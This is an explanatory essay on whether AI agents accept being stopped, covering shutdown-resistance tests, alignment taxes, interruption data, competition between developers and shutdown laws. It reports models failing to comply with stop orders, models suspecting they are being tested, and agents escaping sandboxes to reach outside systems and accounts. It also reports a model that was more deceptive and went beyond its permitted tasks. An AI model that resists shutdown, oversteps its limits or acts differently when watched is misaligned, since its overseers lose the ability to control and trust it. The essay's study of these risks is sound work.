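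Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared two conditions that differed only in whether a shortcut helped to complete the task. Models took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. The rules allowed it in both conditions, so unclear rules can't explain the difference. Usefulness to the task therefore influences what models do, although using a permitted shortcut is not defiance.

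A model may also respond differently to a stop order if it suspects a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it did not comply. With an advance warning, it failed to comply in fewer runs, but it raised this possibility in 89% of them. One of the post's authors compared the model to an escape room player who is told that taking the next key will end the game early and assumes that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway. Suspicion may have made the model less compliant in these runs, but in other tests it could make a model behave better than it would in real use.

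ShutdownMod doesn't measure how often the tested models recognised the test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The averages were 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the judges found the SWE-chat tests about as realistic as real use. Non-compliance on SWE-chat was 1.4%, between the rates for the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that the more recognisable tests hid resistance. But the collections differ in too many ways to rule it out.

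ShutdownMod also does not measure anything a model might do to prevent people from issuing a stop request, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. A model that persuaded its operators never to stop it would get a perfect score.

All these tests gave the models their goals in the prompt. If training had left a model with a goal of its own, telling it that shutdown takes priority might not be enough to make it stop. A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested replacing the maths problems with a goal instilled by further training, and one of the post's authors expected this to make shutdown resistance stronger. Biyani and colleagues propose running ShutdownMod on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

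## What interruptions cost in deployed agents, and the pressure of competition

Tests of how models respond to a stop order don't measure what a developer loses by building a model that obeys it. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and Thorstad's safety tax is the same idea. Here, the tax is the output, speed or sales that a developer gives up by making an agent easy to stop. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised it.

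Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, separates three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is how much worse the system does its work than an unaligned one. The development tax is the extra research time, computing power and human feedback needed to build it. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before it is ready. A neutral agent could incur all three. It may settle for a shorter run and a weaker memo. Repeated attempts at an eight-hour task would use a lot of computing power, and testing whether the agent evades its stop button takes time. In the worst case, which the LessWrong entry *alignment tax* calls "Max Tax", a safe system loses all its performance, so people must choose between an unsafe system and none.

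An agent's willingness to stop is different from how often it stops. An agent that accepts shutdown may work as fast as any other until somebody stops it, whereas one that waits for approval loses time whenever it waits. The studies of deployed agents measure waits and interruptions, but none compares two agents that differ only in whether they accept shutdown.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

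Some agents run for much longer. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes single runs of its coding agent, Codex, that regularly spend more than six hours on one task. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex worked for each user per day, adding together the time of parallel agents. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Users outside OpenAI ran their agents far less, and most people with individual accounts never ran two at once.

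If a user stops a 45-second turn halfway, the agent loses less than half a minute of work. Most stops are probably easy to clean up after, because Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. That estimate came from one of its own models, which had incomplete information about what the agents were connected to. A stop midway through a six-hour run can destroy far more work, so the losses are concentrated among a small group of heavy users. That group includes the companies' own staff, whose habits may preview how other people will use agents.

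### How often people step in

Claude Code users with about ten sessions of experience interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. If interruptions were independent, a 20-turn session would have a 64% chance of including at least one for the newer users and an 85% chance for the experienced ones.

Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 do so in over 40%. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users could also be interrupting more often because they take on harder tasks.

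Users interrupted most often to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. These users mostly wanted better work from the agent, so an agent that stops immediately is more useful to them.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied some of the recorded sessions in ShutdownMod, found that users interrupted coding agents in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to the result after about 46% of prompts. Users interrupted more often than the agents stopped to ask a question. Anthropic found the reverse for Claude Code, which also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The studies differ in their users and methods, so the difference may not be due to the agents.

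In tools like these, a user interrupts by pressing a key, and the program around the model halts the model. The figures therefore show how often people want an agent to stop, but not whether the model would have stopped if the choice had been left to it.

### What approval steps cost

Many coding agents work inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer, and must ask before doing anything outside it, such as connecting to the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions fell outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user for approval. When a second AI agent reviewed these actions instead, only 3 led the coding agent to stop for the user's input.

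The delay depends mostly on how quickly the user answers. The following table assumes that each action takes six seconds and that a user who is busy elsewhere takes five minutes to respond. It leaves out the second agent's review time.

| | User approves | Second agent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Stops that wait for the user | 720 | 3 |
| Working time | 16.7 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Waiting time | 60 hours | 15 minutes |
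| Total | 76.7 hours | 16.9 hours |

If the user sits at the screen and answers within ten seconds, the 720 approvals add only two hours, or 12%, but the user can do little else. Trębacz and colleagues write of "large productivity costs" because people who run a team of agents can't have them all halt every few minutes. A better sandbox also reduces the waiting. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure comes from the company that sells the editor.

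Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the checks. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

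If a person refuses 13.6% of requests to run dangerous commands, approval prompts take a lot of time for the protection they give. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks to run a dangerous command. The person then has to read about 7,350 prompts to stop one, which takes about 20 hours at ten seconds each.

Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). If approval steps caused the whole difference, they would reduce other users' output by a fifth. But the company describes no control group, and the teams that adopted auto mode first may already have been more productive. In a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't make people safer. He notes that the automatic check still missed 11% of the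 dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks by outsiders.

These figures measure the burden of approving an agent's actions in advance, not the burden of having an agent that accepts shutdown. Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require approval for every action. The company benefits from that rule because it sells agents that work without approval, but its experiment does support the argument. People who stop approving actions in advance depend on noticing trouble and on the agent stopping when told, so an agent that reliably stops is more valuable when approval is more burdensome.

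### Why a small tax can decide a sale

A buyer can find out within a day which of two agents finishes more work, but may never learn whether either would disable its stop mechanism in some unusual situation. If keeping an agent shutdownable makes it 2% slower than an otherwise identical competitor, it could lose far more than 2% of its customers, because speed is the only difference they can see.

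Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant alignment tax. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the danger that a faster rival will release first is more vivid before a release than a harm that may never happen. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* adds that a safety method can compete well on cost and performance but still arrive too late. If a stoppable agent is as good as its rival but comes out a year later, buyers may have already built their work around the rival.

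A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can lead two developers, A and B, to a result that both dislike. They share a market worth 100, and each can build either an agent that is easy to stop or a slightly faster one that is hard to stop. If both build the same kind, each sells 50. If only one builds the faster agent, it sells 60 and the other sells 40. The faster agents sometimes cause accidents that put buyers off all AI agents, so each developer loses an average of 8 in sales for every faster agent on the market.

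| | B's agent is easy to stop | B's agent is faster |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is easy to stop** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 32, B earns 52 |
| **A's agent is faster** | A earns 52, B earns 32 | A earns 34, B earns 34 |

Developer A does better with the faster agent whatever B does. It earns 52 instead of 50 if B's agent is easy to stop, and 34 instead of 32 if B's agent is faster. B has the same choice, so both build faster agents and earn 34 each, when both could have earned 50. A's decision depends only on whether the extra sales of 10 exceed the 8 it loses through its own agent's accidents. A ignores the 8 that B loses through those accidents and any harm to people outside the market.

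A small change in these numbers reverses the result. Suppose a developer loses 12 instead of 8 when its own agent causes accidents, because its customers leave or sue. If B's agent is easy to stop, A then earns 48 with the faster agent and 50 with the one that is easy to stop. If B's agent is faster, A earns 30 with the faster agent and 32 with the one that is easy to stop. Both developers now build agents that are easy to stop. The same happens if buyers can partly see the difference and the faster agent attracts only 6 in extra sales instead of 10. Whether competition pushes developers away from stoppable agents therefore depends on the extra sales and the developer's own losses from accidents, and the studies of deployed agents measure neither.

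### Buyers who want control

The interruption data suggest that many buyers already value a working stop key. An agent that ignored it would most annoy experienced users, who press it most and probably spend the most. Large customers also seem to want a say in how freely agents act. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, but at first left it optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. Administrators can also switch auto mode off for their whole organisation.

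Accidents make buyers more attentive. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, took over outside accounts and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer whose agent did this to a customer would probably lose more than it could earn by making the agent a few percent faster.

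But buyers see every day whether the stop key halts an agent that is reading files, and they almost never see whether an agent with strong reasons to continue would get around it. Competition will therefore produce good stop keys more reliably than it produces agents with no motive to get around them. Published test results for named models, such as ShutdownMod's, can give buyers some of the missing information, although a developer can train a model to do well on a known test.

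### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends, the model had improved on what OpenAI calls model laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off", and that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

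This is the most direct sign from a developer that persistence and restraint can conflict in a leading model. But it concerns only one model, and OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. The reports also don't describe the model ignoring an order to stop. An agent can exceed its permissions without resisting shutdown, or the reverse.

OpenAI gave up only part of the new model's value, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month. Customers lost only the improvement between versions. The decision also followed a summer of incidents, when another accident would have been especially damaging to the company. In the two-developer model, this is like raising the loss from accidents from 8 to 12, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would accept the same tax in a year with fewer incidents.

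In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous capabilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses while its rivals continue is in a position like that of a developer that earns 32 while the other earns 52.

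A pause in development is a company's decision about what to train or release, whereas shutdownability is a property of an agent. A pause is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to stop when told. Anthropic's change of policy is evidence of how much competition a company thinks it can ignore, but it doesn't make Claude harder to switch off.

By September, both companies were calling for slower AI development. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the OpenAI decision, they also said they would limit their own pace. Such a promise is easier to keep if rivals make it too, because a shared promise moves both developers towards the cell where each earns 50. But each still gains by breaking it as long as nobody can check.

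OpenAI also stopped some of its own work that month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, exploited a weakness in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Even a perfectly shutdownable agent would have kept running for those two and a half hours, because nobody had told it to stop. Developers who want to be able to stop agents therefore need people who can decide quickly as well as agents that obey.

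### Laws that require a way to stop

A law that binds every developer removes the advantage of building the faster agent, as long as regulators can detect violations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for an agent that could otherwise leave a database half moved. Developers that break the rules for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

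These rules do not apply yet. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first date is 16 months later than originally planned.

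Most coding agents, which people now leave running longer than other agents, fall outside the high-risk category, so the Act will not require them to have a stop button. The Act also regulates what the person overseeing a system can do, but not the agent's preferences. A button that works in every ordinary test could therefore satisfy the Act even if the agent would try to avoid being stopped in an untested situation. The Act's separate robustness requirement for high-risk systems may cover part of this gap, depending on how regulators interpret it.

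California's legislature passed a broader rule, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but it did not become law. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the bill covered models by size, it would have applied to the most capable coding agents, unlike the EU's rules.

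Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were, and said smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require them to be able to shut their models down.

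The vetoed duty would have raised the development tax similarly for every large developer, so none would have gained much of an advantage over the others. It would not have required the models themselves to accept shutdown. It also covered only copies that the developer controls, so it would not have applied to an agent that had already copied itself to someone else's servers.
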